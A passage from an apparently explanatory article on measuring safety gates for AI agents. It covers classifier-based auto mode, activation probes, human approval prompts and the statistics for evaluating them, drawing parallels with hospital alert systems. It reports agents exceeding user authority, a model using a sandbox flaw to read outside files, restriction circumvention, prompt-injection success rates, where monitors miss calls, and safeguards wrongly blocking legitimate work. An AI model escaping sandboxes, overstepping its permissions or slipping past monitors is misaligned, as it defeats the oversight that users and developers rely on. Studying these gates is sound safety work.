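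Gates can also interfere with one another. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation based on 130,000 critical-care admissions, in which using one predictive model could impair both that model and others. Similarly, if a developer adds a second gate that stops the obvious attacks, those left for the first gate will be harder to detect on average, and its detection rate may fall even though the gate hasn't changed. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem at King's College Hospital, where existing warning systems had already influenced the records used to evaluate new models.

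### How to recover the missing outcomes

The first step is to run the gate silently. The probe scores every call and the system records what the gate would have done, but every call proceeds as before. The developer can then count false alarms per task on real traffic and see what happens after calls that the gate would have blocked. Because a silent gate doesn't stop attacks, existing approvals for dangerous tools should stay in place. A silent trial also can't show how the agent reacts to a block.

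The second step, which can begin during the silent trial and continue once the gate is on, is to review a random sample of unflagged calls. Each call has a chance q of review, which can depend on its score but must never be zero. An unauthorised call found in this way represents 1/q such calls, so

estimated number of unauthorised calls = sum of 1/q over those found

This method is called inverse-probability weighting. In the example, suppose the developer reviews every call that gate B flags, half of the calls that score between the two cut-offs, and one in twenty of the rest.

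| Group | Calls | Share reviewed | Unauthorised calls found | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by gate B | 159 | All | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Between the cut-offs | 921 | 1 in 2 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Lowest scores | 8,920 | 1 in 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| All calls | 10,000 | | 76 | | 110 |

The estimated detection rate is 60/110, or 55%, close to the true 60%. Without the weights it would be 60/76, or 79%. The estimate is still rough, because the single find in the lowest group adds 20 calls to the estimated total of 110. Without that find, the estimated rate would be 67%. Sampling more heavily near the cut-off reduces the error. With about 900 reviews of unflagged calls, the standard error on the number of missed calls is about 15, compared with 20 if the developer had sampled the same number evenly.

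The weights also magnify labelling errors. If reviewers wrongly marked 1% of the legitimate calls in the lowest group as unauthorised, they would add about 90 attacks that never happened to the total. A second person should therefore check every call marked unauthorised in that group. Incidents that users report belong in a separate group with a weight of 1, because they aren't a random sample.

The third step is to replay blocked calls in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment as it was just before the block. The developer lets the call run and follows the agent to the end of the task, then repeats the replay with the block in place. The developer needs several runs of each because agents can act differently from one run to the next. A sandbox can't reproduce a bank or another company's server, and it must be secure. Anthropic reports that in one of thousands of trials at an outside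 tester, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in the sandbox to read files outside it.

The last step is to introduce the gate in stages, choosing at random which teams or customers get it first. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the equivalent for hospitals, a cluster-randomised trial in which some caregivers have access to the model and others don't. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al.) reports a trial of this kind. A simple before-and-after comparison would also pick up the effects of any other changes made at the same time, such as a new version of the agent.

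Randomising by team accounts for changes in users' habits as well as in the agent's behaviour, but it needs more data because tasks within a team are similar. With 100 tasks per team and a correlation of just 0.01 between them, the trial needs about twice as many tasks. Detecting the fall in successful attacks from the earlier example, from 1% to 0.5% of tasks, would then require more than 12,000 tasks in each group.

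Even in medicine, many evaluations of predictive models don't measure outcomes. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* reviewed 44 studies of models in use. Outcomes improved in 22 studies and did not improve in 10. The other 12 did not evaluate outcomes and often reported only measures of the model's performance.

### How well people review prompts

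Many agents already have a human gate, a prompt for the user to approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. If only 1% of prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

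In a controlled study, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, in each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The automated classifier that has since replaced these prompts blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised detection only to 89.6%.

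Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to frequent warnings. However, testers who saw many prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways. The testers were also working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake.

In the earlier escalation example, a review was worthwhile only if the reviewer's detection rate exceeded the wrongful-denial rate by at least 21 percentage points. These testers fell short of that even early in their sessions. Reviewers who saw only a gate's flags might do better, because they would see fewer prompts and a larger share would be dangerous.

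Hospitals have the same concern about frequent false alarms. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports a live comparison of a new model with NEWS2, a standard early-warning score. About 16% of NEWS2's alerts were correct, compared with 60% of the new model's red alerts, but NEWS2 caught more of the patients who deteriorated. If fatigue makes staff ignore alerts, some of NEWS2's extra detections may not lead to action.

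People also turn gates off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. A gate that users turn off protects fewer calls than its detection rate suggests.

### Claude Code's auto mode

The classifier in that study is part of auto mode, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in detail. It is a text monitor, not an activation probe. A language model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's reasoning, which might contain persuasive excuses, or the tool results, which might contain planted instructions.

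Auto mode allows tools that can't change anything, and file edits inside the user's project, without running the classifier. For other calls, the classifier's first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is tuned to be cautious. If it flags a call, a second stage reasons about the same text and makes the final decision.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. At a threshold probability of 5%, adding the second stage is worthwhile if fewer than about 4% of calls are dangerous.

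The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases because an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Fayyazi and colleagues use matched tasks to isolate the same difficulty for probes.

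Neither account of auto mode gives the base rate of unauthorised calls. If 1% of calls were unauthorised, about two-thirds of blocks would be correct, and net benefit at a 5% threshold would be 0.0081. If 0.01% were unauthorised, only 2% of blocks would be correct, and the gate would be slightly worse than no gate at the same 5% threshold.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope wasn't. The agents took 253 state-changing actions, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were file edits that bypassed the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones, so it flagged both kinds at about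 the same rate.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload. Their test also predates changes to auto mode, including one to give the classifier more information about the repository. But harmful calls can bypass any gate, including one driven by a probe, so an evaluator should count harmful calls that never reach the gate as misses.

When auto mode blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason and lets it try something else. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it hands control to the user. Anthropic says a false alarm usually requires one retry, but does not report how often agents recover. In Ahad and colleagues' small test of a different defence, agents never recovered from a false block.

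Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that roughly 10% of sessions at one customer included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call and independent errors, false alarms alone would produce that figure in sessions of about 26 checked calls. The customer would have to review the denied calls to know how many denials were correct, because the session rate doesn't show this.

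Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages depend on how many sessions of each kind were flagged. If 20 in every 10,000 sessions contained such an action in both modes, and all 20 were flagged, then flagging 317 manual sessions and 833 auto-mode sessions per 10,000 would produce the same percentages. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. A randomised roll-out that counted harm across all sessions would avoid both problems.

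### Activation probes on live traffic

Anthropic runs activation probes on live traffic to detect cybersecurity misuse. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a probe that screens all of Fable 5's traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a language-model classifier. The two scores together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Fable 5.1 has the same design. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agentic tasks, but the probes, like the Gemini probes, are meant to detect harmful use of the model, not whether a user authorised a particular tool call.

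On a benchmark in which agents develop software exploits, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes (over 99%). The flags came after an average of 27 turns, and an agent can take many actions in that time. Since every episode involved exploit development, the test cannot measure the false-alarm rate.

Anthropic tested how Fable 5.1's safeguards treat searches for software vulnerabilities, using real traffic sampled from its monitoring probes. If the sample contains only traffic that those probes detected, the test leaves out anything they missed. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks legitimate defensive work less often than Fable 5 but more often than Opus 5. Users can't tell from this comparison how often a legitimate task will be interrupted.

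| Needed to judge net benefit | Auto mode (text classifier) | Cyber safeguards (probe, then classifier) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate in live traffic | Not given | Not given |
| Detection rate | 83% of 52 known cases | 407 of 410 exploit episodes for Fable 5 |
| False alarms | 0.4% of calls; none given per task | Compared between models; none given per task |
| What happens after a block | Agent retries; no recovery rate | An older model usually takes over; no completion rate for legitimate tasks |

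Anthropic's internal monitoring found that Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which resembles a base rate. The figure covers only one kind of unauthorised behaviour and only the cases the monitoring caught, so the full rate could be much higher.

Anthropic also runs what it calls prompt-injection probes, which screen tool results and warn the agent about suspicious content. Anthropic doesn't specify in its account of auto mode whether these probes read activations. In tests where Fable 5.1 operated a computer, attacks succeeded in 0.07% of attempts both with and without the probes. In browser tests, the rate fell from 2.64% to zero, but Anthropic had turned on the probes and auto mode's classifier together, so their effects can't be separated in this result.

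The same browser tests show why it matters what happens after a flag. When Fable 5.1's misuse safeguards flag a request, an older model usually answers it instead, so a false alarm is less disruptive than it would be if the request were refused. However, with the injection defences off, the older models handled about 16% of the attempts and accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. An attack was therefore about 14 times as likely to succeed after a switch to an older model, although the attempts that triggered a switch may have differed in other ways.
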